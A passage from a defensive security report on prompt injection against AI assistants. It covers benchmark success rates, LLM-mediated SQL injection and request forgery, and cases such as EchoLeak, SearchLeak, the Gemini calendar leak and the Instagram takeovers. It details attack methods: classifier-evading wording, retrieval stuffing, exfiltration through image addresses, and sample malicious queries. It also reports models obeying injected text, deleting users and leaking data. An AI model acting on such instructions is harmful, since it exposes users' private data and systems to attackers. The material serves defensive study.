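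In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team were more hopeful. They expected prompt injection to become largely preventable, as buffer overflows have. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run it as code. These attacks were a major problem in the early 2000s. They still occur, but several layers of protection and safer designs now prevent most of them.

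The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest, since neither expects a complete fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They hope that most attackers will give up if an attack costs more than it earns.

The disagreement is partly about what defeated the buffer overflow. David C counts it among the flaws that separating data from instructions can solve, citing a feature in ARM processors that labels memory by purpose and enforces the labels. If that separation was the main reason, the comparison gives little cause for optimism about prompt injection, because language models lack it. If buffer overflows were defeated mostly by many partial defences, the same approach might work again. Both contributed, so the precedent doesn't settle the question.

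David C's argument also has a gap. Without a built-in separation, nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, but that doesn't mean the failure rate must stay high. Security engineers accept small risks elsewhere, such as a stranger guessing a long random password. But they can calculate the odds of that, and the stranger can't improve them with better wording, as a prompt injection attacker can.

If David C is right, attackers will keep finding wording that works, and companies that give models powerful tools without firm limits may face a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused for websites. If Bullwinkel and colleagues are right, injection will become too expensive for ordinary criminals, and the surrounding software will contain most of the remaining attacks. Lower attack success rates in tests of models would fit both forecasts, so a better test would be how much it costs to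 attack a complete application after skilled people have had months to adapt to its defences.

### How often current models give way

An injection success rate means little without the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards around the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the AI security company Gray Swan of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. A single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99% by the hundredth. The slower rise suggests that almost all attacks failed in some scenarios, while in others they succeeded early.

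Gray Swan also ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, in which only 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded. That figure includes every failed idea participants tried, whereas the other test used strong attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The highest success rate was 8.5%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that controlled a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

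Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess. However, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also met certain conditions, which nearly always included hiding what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them weaker.

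Those models are now old. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes newer results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the model's tests. The benchmark came from work by Anthropic, Gray Swan and two government institutes, and according to the Japanese site TechFeed it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tools and screen control. A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report its results. The table gives the share of successful attacks when the attacker had up to 15 attempts.

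| Model | Developer | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | System card | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | System card | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | System card | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | System card | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | System card | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Tracker | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Tracker | 64.7% |
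| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Tracker | 94.3% |

The two tests may have used different attacks, so small differences between their results mean little, but the gap between 2% and 94% is large enough to matter. A company that replaced its provider's model with a free one could make attacks far easier without changing any of its own code. None of these reports mentions filters around the models, though a finished product might add them.

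Anthropic's early 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by the website SuperAlign, cover prompt injection with and without added safeguards. Against an agent that controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding setting, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, with or without safeguards.

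Anthropic later reported no successful attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, which The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they surely were not, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. According to the same article, OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but also that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

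The improvement is real, but tests lose their value as developers train against known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained another model to find new attacks. Developers also can't count on more capable models to be safer. Across the 13 models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attacks, and that link could easily have been due to chance.

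Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. The 44 attacks in the competition's benchmark that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, with only small changes of wording. These results favour David C's view that attackers can keep finding general weaknesses, although the low success rates against the best current models suggest that finding them now takes more effort, as Bullwinkel and colleagues hoped.

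### Instructions from an ordinary service

In December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro found instructions for his AI agent in replies from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computing services. He was using the company's official command-line tool to query his servers, databases and bills. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some queries began to fail after about an hour of normal use. Instead of the usual answer, he received 7,153 bytes of English text with requests for the agent to provide the computer's login name, its public internet address and the email address attached to the user's code. The requests also covered the agent's task, the instructions it was working under and the tools it could use.

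The developer sent nothing back. He checked that the connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain and found no sign that anything on his computer had altered the traffic. According to *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he got the same text with a different program, as long as it identified itself exactly as the official tool did. These are one person's tests, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company then confirmed that it had sent the text.

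Alibaba Cloud described the text as a security measure. The company said that frequent requests from an agent had triggered a rule against automated abuse, and that it wanted details of the agent's surroundings to distinguish suspicious traffic from ordinary use. It promised to take such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. This explanation is incomplete, because the developer also received the text after a single request. There is no evidence that any agent disclosed data, so this was at most an attempted injection.

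The company may reasonably have wanted to know what was sending it thousands of requests, but it could have asked the customer. Instead, it asked his agent, in a reply he might never have read, for details unrelated to his queries. The certificate was genuine, but it proved only where the text came from. A reply from the shop's payment service, or an error message from a supplier's website, could also contain instructions for the assistant, and the application should not trust those instructions just because it knows the sender.

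## How model output reaches databases, browsers and servers

A prompt injection changes the text that a model produces, and the damage depends on where the application sends that text. Plain text on a customer's screen can mislead her. The application could also use the text as a database query, an address for the server to fetch, or part of a web page that her browser runs. Security engineers call a component a sink if it does something consequential with the data it receives.

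In an LLM-mediated attack, the attacker's input passes through a language model before it reaches a vulnerable sink. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a path that is much the same for many well-known web flaws. The attacker's text enters the model's context through a chat message or a document. The model turns it into a query, a tool argument or formatted text, and the application passes this to a sink that treats it as trusted because it came from inside the application. The flaw is usually in the sink or in the code just before it, and it would exist with any model. The model gives the attacker a route to components that outsiders often can't reach directly.

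The model also translates English requests into SQL. A filter that searches chat messages for SQL will find none in such a request, because the SQL first appears in the model's output.

### Classic flaws with a model in the path

In cross-site scripting, an attacker's script runs in another person's browser. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a version of this on the chat site of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. His prompt contained a script in Base64, an encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked the model to decode it and reply with nothing else. The flaw was in the site's display code, which inserted the reply into the page as working HTML. The browser then ran the script, which could read the token that kept the user logged in. If the shop's support page treats customers' messages as plain text but displays the assistant's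 replies as HTML, it has the same flaw, and the script would run in a staff member's browser.

Template injection happens on the server. A template engine fills the blanks in a page or an email, and many engines also evaluate small expressions between special markers. In one agent that Fengyu Liu and colleagues examined in 2025, the flaw was in the application code that called the engine, which passed the model's reply as the template itself instead of as a value to insert into one. An attacker who got the model to repeat an expression could make the server evaluate it and, from there, run operating-system commands.

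Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian illustrate command injection with CVE-2025-5277, a flaw in aws-mcp-server, a program that lets AI assistants run commands for Amazon's cloud services. If a second command was attached to a permitted one, the program ran both. Developers often run the program on their own machines, where an attacker can't connect to it, but the attacker can hide an instruction in a shared code file. If the developer's assistant reads that file and the developer then asks for a list of storage folders, the model may attach the attacker's command to the one that lists the folders. The flaw would exist even if no model used the program.

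An even simpler flaw is a missing access check. In an insecure direct object reference, the application fetches a record by its number without checking whether the user is allowed to see it. In November 2025, Sumit Shah reported that a public shop chatbot took an order number from the conversation, passed it to a lookup function and gave out the customer's email and delivery address. The order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were at most a million to try, and nothing limited the rate of requests. The flaw was in the lookup function, and the model worked as its developers intended.

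Server-side request forgery, the flaw Microsoft's testers found in a video service, can occur when a tool accepts a web address from the model. The flaw is in the tool, which fetches any address it receives.

An attack can also exploit the server first and affect the model later. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case in which a malicious web page makes a victim's browser, already logged in to an AI assistant, send a request that stores a false memory, such as a wrong account number for payments. The flaw is in the server code that saves memories without checking that the user meant to save them. The model reads the memory only later, perhaps in an unrelated conversation. This scenario is constructed, whereas the cases above, except request forgery, all come from published reports.

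### The order database in two designs

The shop's developers could let the model write its own SQL. The assistant could then answer almost any question about orders, and the application would run each query through the account that can read every customer's orders. A sentence in the instructions would tell the model to look up only the logged-in customer's orders. When customer 4417 asks where her last parcel went, the model might write:

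`SELECT address FROM orders WHERE customer_number = 4417 ORDER BY date DESC LIMIT 1`

Now someone logged in as customer 9032 types that he is auditing this week's deliveries and needs the name and address on every order. If his request outweighs the developers' sentence, the model might write:

`SELECT name, address FROM orders WHERE date > CURRENT_DATE - 7`

This query contains no stray apostrophe or other syntax trick. The database confirms that the account may read the table and returns every row. The application adds the rows to the context, and the model lists them in its reply. The only safeguard is one sentence of English, which would also be the only protection against deletion if the account could change data.

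In the other design, the developers write the query themselves:

`SELECT date, total, address FROM orders WHERE order_number = ? AND customer_number = ?`

The model can fill in only the order number. The application takes the customer number from the login session, the server's own record of who is logged in, and binds both values to the placeholders. When customer 9032 makes the same request, the model may comply just as readily, but the tool accepts only one order number at a time and has no argument that could mean "every order this week". If the model supplies the number of someone else's order, the database finds no row with both that order number and customer number 9032. Repeated attempts give him only what he could already see on his account page.

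The design is easy to get wrong. If the tool also takes the customer number from the model, the attacker can ask for a different one. If a developer forgets the second condition, the query is still properly parameterised but discloses any order to anyone, as Shah's chatbot did.

Even with a correct fixed query, a hostile review could still lead the assistant to look up the current customer's own order at the wrong moment. Fixed queries are also less flexible, because nobody can ask which of a customer's orders included a kettle until a developer has written a query for that. A shop can probably manage with a dozen fixed queries, but a company whose analysts ask new questions every day may well want free-form SQL, and then it has to limit what a bad query can do.

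### The prompt-to-SQL study

The first study of this problem, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023), examined applications built with LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to other software. LangChain put the user's question and a description of the database tables into the model's context. The model wrote a query, LangChain ran it without further checks, and the model used the results to write an answer. One version of the chatbot could run only one query per question, while an agent version could run several.

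The researchers built a small job-advertisement site whose chatbot had full rights over the database, leaving the model as the only safeguard. They ran each of seven attacks 30 times against GPT-3.5. Three attacks were run against LangChain's standard instructions, and for the other four the researchers added rules, such as a ban on any query that changes data. In two of the attacks, the attacker wrote the malicious text into a database record beforehand, and it took effect when an innocent user asked about job advertisements. To test four defences, the researchers then rebuilt the attacks on a bookshop application with about two million reviews.

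| Attack | Success, single query | Success, agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Read-only account |
| Change a record | 100% | 100% | Read-only account |
| Copy the table of users | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Delete a table despite a rule | 100% | 100% | Read-only account |
| Read another user's data despite a rule | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
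| Falsify an answer through a stored record | 100% | 60% | Second model |
| Change a victim's email address through a stored record | Not possible | 100% | Read-only account, second model |

The rules in the instructions stopped the crudest attempts, such as a plain order to ignore the rules and delete a table. But the model complied when the attacker's message included a fake record showing that the same order had already succeeded. An attacker could read another user's data just by claiming to be that user.

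A read-only database account was the simplest of the four defences. It prevents changes whatever the model writes, but most databases' ordinary permissions apply to whole tables, so it doesn't stop one customer from seeing another's address in the same table. Query rewriting prevents this by using a program to replace each mention of a sensitive table in the model's query with a smaller query that returns only the current user's rows. A request for every email address then returns only that user's address. This protects data almost as well as the fixed query and still lets the model write its own queries, provided that the rewriting program recognises every way of referring to the table.

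Preloading puts the user's own data into the context so that the chatbot needs to query the database less often. It becomes expensive when there is a lot of data. The last defence was a second model that checked query results for hidden instructions before the first model received them. It added about 0.4 seconds per question, or 8 to 20% of the total time, while rewriting queries took under two milliseconds. Pedro and colleagues regard the second model as a partial measure because an attacker can try to inject instructions into it too. It was also the only defence that stopped the falsified-answer attack, which needs no forbidden query.

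The researchers repeated the attacks on six other models of the time. Guanaco and Tulu couldn't run the agent reliably, so the researchers attacked only the single-query version with them. Every attack they could test there succeeded, though Tulu was too erratic to test the falsified answer. Nearly every attack worked on the other four models, but GPT-4 needed more elaborate prompts, and the attack on the victim's email address failed against it. That attack changed the address with PaLM 2 and Llama 2, but these models then left traces in the reply or repeated the update endlessly.

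These models are long out of date, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report that similar techniques failed against the newer models they tried in 2026. But a model that follows instructions more closely would not prevent the three attacks on the standard instructions, because they overrode none of them. The chatbot had permission to run any query, and the user asked for one.

The published version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), added a second library, LlamaIndex, with similar results. It also added a test of five real applications, in which a hired red team found such vulnerabilities in all five. This makes it harder to dismiss the earlier results as a product of a deliberately weak test site.

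### TicketOracle, an experiment on request forgery

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a website that sells concert tickets, to find out how much the choice of model matters when the application stays the same. Its assistant has one tool, which takes a web address from the model, fetches it and returns the response. The tool should fetch only event pages, but nothing in its code enforces this. An administrative service on the same machine lists and deletes users. It accepts connections only from the machine itself, so outsiders can't reach it directly, but the assistant's tool can.

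In four of the five scenarios, the attacker types a request into the chat with the address to fetch. The aims are to check whether a service is running on a particular port (a numbered connection point), to read users' personal details, to delete a user, and to make a change through an address that returns an empty response. In the fifth, the attacker hides the request in a concert review, and an ordinary user triggers it by asking what people thought of the show.

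For the fifth scenario, the table shows results for a version of the site whose system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The direct attacks targeted the version without those rules. Each figure is the number of successes in ten trials the researchers ran in April 2026.

| Model | Port | Personal data | Deletion | Empty response | Hidden in review, with rules |
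|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code was equally vulnerable in every row. A tester who tried these attacks on the site with GPT-5.2 might have reported no problem, and if the company later switched to Llama, it would have exposed its administrative service to anyone who tried the same attacks. A failed exploit may therefore show only that the current model refused it. To find the flaw, the tester has to check what the tool would fetch if the model complied.

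The refusals also don't depend consistently on how serious the harm is. GPT-oss never disclosed personal data but deleted a user every time. Gemini also deleted users, though it refused to probe a port. This may be because port scanning looks like hacking, while deleting a user looks like routine administration.

The figures are less precise than they look. All ten trials for each model and scenario took place in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter over the trials and were almost single words by the end of the port test. Ten such refusals are closer to one observation than to ten. Even if the trials had been independent, zero successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

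Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also report that the added rules blocked every direct attack but made Llama more vulnerable to the hidden one, with successes rising from six in ten to ten in ten. That difference is small for so few trials, and the attack had also changed, since the review now included a claim that the list of permitted addresses had been extended. For GPT-oss, successes fell from five to none. It is safer to conclude that the list did not protect Llama, because it existed only as sentences in the context, where a review could contradict it. If the application built each address itself from an event number, there would be no list in the context for a review to contradict.

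### Following tainted data through a model

Developers usually look for such paths with taint analysis. An analysis tool marks data from outside as tainted, follows it through the source code from one variable to the next, and reports any that reaches a sink without passing a check that makes it safe. For the shop's old search box, that path is a series of steps in the code.

The analysis can't trace the series through the model, because the code sends text to the provider and receives different text, and nothing in the code specifies how the output depends on the input. The analysis therefore has to assume a relationship between them. If it treats all output as tainted whenever any input is tainted, it will raise an alarm for nearly everything the shop assistant does, because every context contains a customer's message. Many of these alarms will be false. For example, the refund tool may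 limit the amount in a way the analysis doesn't detect, or perhaps no wording could make the model produce the exact text that the sink would need. If the analysis instead treats the model's output as clean, as it might for an outside service it has no information about, it will miss every attack described so far.

Some paths are hard to find under either assumption. A hostile review enters the database in one web request and the model's context in another, perhaps weeks later, so an analysis of single requests won't connect the two. In many agents, the software picks the function to run by looking up a name from the model's output, so the code contains no direct call from the model to the refund tool. An attacker can also influence an action without supplying any of its data, as when a review leads the assistant to refund an order whose number came from the shop's own database. A search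 for SQL injection won't flag a missing ownership check, because the query correctly uses a placeholder for the order number.

Analysts therefore combine tracing with attempted attacks. LLMSmith, a tool by Tong Liu and colleagues, traces paths from user input through the model to functions that execute code, then tries to exploit them with prompts. It found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Pedro and colleagues built an automated detector for SQL attacks that found 48% of the attacks their red team had carried out on the five applications. The detector is still useful because it can run every night.

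### Can AI repair these flaws?

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) started with 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers reconstructed by hand how an attacker would exploit each one. The attack had to pass through a language model in only 41 cases. Another 75 vulnerabilities affected software built around language models, but an attacker could exploit them without the model's output.

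The 41 cases were serious, with 51.2% in the highest severity class. This may partly be because the researchers chose components listed by a platform that pays for reports of flaws. They also left out cases without enough evidence, so 41 is probably an undercount.

They then tested 20 automatic repair systems on both groups, each combining one of five repair programs with one of four models. Two of the programs could handle only Python code. A repair counted as correct if the software still built, all variants of the attack failed and the normal functions still worked. On average, the systems repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involved a model and 36.6% of the others. The best system, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41.

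The average hides large differences between types of flaw. Adding up the results of all 20 combinations gives these rates:

| What happens to the model's output | Flaws | Correct repairs |
|---|---|---|
| It runs as code or as an expression | 20 | 34% |
| It runs as a database query | 7 | 12% |
| It selects a tool or fills in the tool's arguments | 7 | 10% |
| It appears on a page as formatted content | 4 | 8% |
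| Other code parses it or acts on its structure | 3 | 55% |

The last two rows are based on very few flaws, so they could easily change with more data. The low rates for queries and tools matter more to the shop because its assistant depends on both.

Of the failed repair attempts that produced a patch, about 72% either left the attack possible or broke a normal function, but not both. LlamaIndex, for example, ran the model's queries directly on a SQLite database, where the ATTACH command let an attacker create files on the server. The repair system blocked queries containing certain words, including harmless queries with a column called "attach". The human developers used a SQLite feature that blocks the action itself, however the query is written.

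In ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatbots, the model's HTML reached users' browsers unfiltered. The repair system made the HTML harmless at one point in the code, but some messages bypassed that point. The developers restored the filter at the last step before display, which every message has to pass. In both cases, the repair system treated the problem as recognising bad output, whereas the developers put the check at the sink, the point where the output is used.

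Repairs of this kind also take more work. The developers' own patches changed a median of 43 lines for flaws that involve a model and 14 for the others. When Ma and colleagues adjusted separately for programming language, severity and each of several other factors, the odds of a correct repair remained a little over 40% lower for flaws that involve a model. When they adjusted for all the factors together, the gap narrowed to about 22%, so those factors probably explain part of the difficulty.

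The tests used stored examples of malicious output instead of a live model. This is a sensible way to test a sink, because the result doesn't depend on whether a particular model refuses on a given day. The shop could test its order tool the same way, by sending it other customers' order numbers directly.

### The takeovers of Instagram accounts

Such a test would probably have caught a flaw that affected thousands of people in spring 2026. Meta, which owns Instagram, had introduced an AI support assistant to help people locked out of their accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story on June 1, reported that hackers said they had taken over prominent accounts by asking the assistant to change the email address linked to them. The affected accounts included one from Barack Obama's White House and one belonging to the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

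The attack took almost no skill. The attacker gave the target's username and a new email address, and promised to send back the code that would arrive there. Willison (2026) rightly remarks that this hardly counts as prompt injection. A real customer with a new email address might make the same request. The message didn't pretend to be a system notice or tell the model to ignore its instructions.

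Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that the assistant used location to recognise account holders, and that attackers imitated the location with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Engadget also reported that attackers had taken over accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Whittaker's later article, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), contradicts this, describing the flaw as limited to accounts without this protection.

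According to Meta's notice to the authorities in Maine, which Whittaker quotes, the company notified at least 20,225 people, and the takeovers began around April 17. The attackers could see private messages, contact details and dates of birth, but Meta said it did not know what they had accessed. A spokesperson said on June 1 that the company had fixed the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) mentions users who reported losing their accounts the next day.

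Meta said in its notice that the assistant had "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code, which failed to compare the email address in the request with the one on file. The system then sent the password reset link to the address the hackers had supplied.

If that account is accurate, the flaw was a missing access check, like the one in Shah's order chatbot, and a better model would not have fixed it. The design was still at fault, because without the check only a refusal by the model could have stopped a stranger, and the model could not reliably verify who was typing. An ordinary password-reset page avoids this problem by sending the link only to the address on file. Meta switched the assistant off and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

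## Extracting data from databases, from context and from trained models

An online shop stores a customer's address in its order database. While the shop's AI assistant handles her support request, the model's context also contains a copy. If the developers later trained a model on old support conversations, the address might end up in the weights as well. An attacker needs a different method to extract the address from each place, and a tester needs different evidence in each case that the result is her real address and not one the model made up.

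### Copying a database through a flaw

Suppose the shop's old order search has an SQL injection flaw. A tester first submits a condition that is always true, then one that is always false. If the responses differ, the tester's text is probably changing the query. Databases keep a catalogue of their own tables and columns, and many accounts can query it like any other table. The tester uses it to find the customer table, then counts the rows and reads them.

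If the page displays query results, one request may return hundreds of rows. If it reveals only whether the search found anything, the tester has to ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the first letter of an email address comes before M. Seven such questions identify one of 128 possible characters, because 2⁷ = 128. An address of 25 characters therefore takes 175 requests, and 10,000 such addresses take 1.75 million. At 50 requests a second, a program would finish in about ten hours, unless the shop limited the request rate or somebody noticed and stopped it.

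A database returns exactly the characters it stores, the same query gives the same rows until somebody changes them, and the row count shows whether an extracted copy is complete. The copy includes only what the application's account can read, and encrypted columns stay unreadable without the key. A penetration tester rarely needs all the data. To prove the flaw without exposing real customers' data, the tester can report the row count and read the records of two fictitious customers that the shop added for the test.

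An answer is weaker proof of data extraction if a model wrote it, as in the chatbots that Pedro and colleagues attacked. The model can drop a row from a long list or, if the query failed, invent a plausible list of customers. The tester should take the evidence from the database log or the tool's raw result.

Parameterised queries and narrower permissions stop further copying, but the shop can't get back the rows an attacker already has. It may still have to reset passwords and warn its customers.

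### EchoLeak, from the inbox to the attacker's server

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adding relevant passages to the context. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email was enough to steal data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how their attack worked.

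The email first had to pass a prompt injection classifier. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Many retrieval systems represent each passage as a point in a space where similar passages lie close together, and pick those nearest to the question. An email on one subject would rarely be close enough to be picked. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on routine subjects such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each section. Microsoft has not published how its retrieval works, but in the researchers' tests Copilot fetched the email for questions on various topics.

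When an employee asked such a question, the email entered Copilot's context along with internal documents. It contained instructions to append the most sensitive information in the context to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot used that address in its reply as the source of an image. Browsers fetch images as soon as they display a page, so the employee didn't have to click anything for the information to reach the server.

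The researchers had to get past two more safeguards. Copilot removed outside links from replies, but only if they were written in the usual way, so the researchers used a less common format. The page also had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the stolen text appeared in that server's log. The researchers also wrote in the email that its reader should never refer to it, which kept it out of the sources Copilot cited.

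Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date Microsoft's fix to May 2025 and the public disclosure to June 11. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 on the standard ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to steal data from a product in real use, which seems too strong because only researchers are known to have used it. Willison, in a post with the same title as Ravia's, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Its newest feature was probably that the victim didn't have to click anything or point Copilot at the email.

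Willison lists three conditions for such a leak: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one prevents the leak. Reddy and Gujral's proposals include tags around outside text, which have the same weakness as role markers. A firmer rule would keep outside email out of any context that contains internal documents, but Copilot could then no longer compare a supplier's offer with last year's contract.

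Blocking individual routes for leaking data did not work for long. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar chain in the enterprise search of the same product a year later. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link that carried the attacker's instructions as a search query. Copilot then searched the mailbox and put an email's subject line, which might contain a security code, into an image address. Microsoft's filter made such images harmless only after the reply was complete, when the browser had already sent the request. This time the allowed domain was Bing, whose image search fetched the attacker's address. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated this flaw critical too. Microsoft has since fixed it.

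Data can also leave without passing through the victim's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in which hidden text in an email led the agent to search the inbox and visit an address containing the data. The request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own network logs.

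### The Gemini calendar case

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a way to leak calendar data without a link or image. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in the description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Google's assistant Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the calendar, including the invitation. It then summarised the user's meetings for a day, including private ones, created a new event with the summary in its description, and gave the user a harmless reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

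SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo as saying that the invite's text was "plausible as a user request". People do ask assistants to summarise a day and put the result in the calendar. A filter for suspicious wording would have found little, and a filter for outside links would have found nothing. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. A more general remedy would be for the assistant to ask the user before it writes anything that other people can see.

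Like EchoLeak, this attack could reach only what the application had put into the context, and the model's output determined which parts were passed on. The model could also have garbled a name or invented a meeting. Testers can rule out such errors by planting a long random string in a private document or event and checking for it in the outgoing data. A string of 20 random letters and digits has more than 10³¹ possible values, so if it appears there, the model copied it.

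### System prompts

The context also contains the developers' instructions, which users often try to read. The Hacker News reports that the security company Praetorian tested an assistant that could fill in forms and got it to write its system prompt into the form fields in Base64. Praetorian considers every field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to a potential way for data to leak, however well the developers have secured the chat window.

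A model asked for its instructions may produce a convincing but fabricated set. Testers who work with the developers can compare the output with the real instructions. An outsider can repeat the request in fresh conversations and check whether the same unusual wording appears each time, but this is weaker evidence because a model can repeat a fabrication.

The shop would lose little if a customer read the refund policy in its prompt, but it would be a serious leak if the prompt also contained a password for the payment service. The developers should therefore keep secrets out of the prompt.

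### Memorised training data

A model's weights can retain parts of the text it was trained on. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights hold the text in some form, from extraction, where the model reproduces it. Not all memorised text is extractable.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues established the basic method in 2021 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a large amount of text, in some runs starting from snippets of web pages. They then ranked the outputs by signs of memorisation, such as GPT-2 assigning a text a much higher probability than a smaller model did, and checked the top candidates against known text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that this early work recovered hundreds of verbatim training sequences, including rare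 and sensitive content. Later work found that memorisation increases with model size and with how often a text recurs in the training data.

Chatbots are harder to test this way because their developers have trained them to answer questions rather than continue a text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this by making ChatGPT repeat one word until, after several hundred repetitions, it began producing other text. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they collected web text that it probably resembled, and counted an output as training data only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched this text exactly. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

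### Ruling out invention and coincidence

A model asked for a customer's record can easily produce a common name, a plausible street and a postcode in the right format. The record may belong to nobody, even if every part of it exists somewhere. Even an exact match with a real text may not show that the text was extracted if it is short or the prompt reveals it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a prompt can make a model output a sentence it has not memorised. Their method searches for a prompt that produces a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, for a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for something a basketball player said in 2026, which the model could not have memorised.

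Their remedy is a matched comparison. The tester gives each text a score, usually the probability that the model continues the opening correctly. For a continuation of several tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of each token given all those before it. The tester then scores similar texts that people wrote after the model's training, which serve as controls. If N is the number of controls, the tester computes

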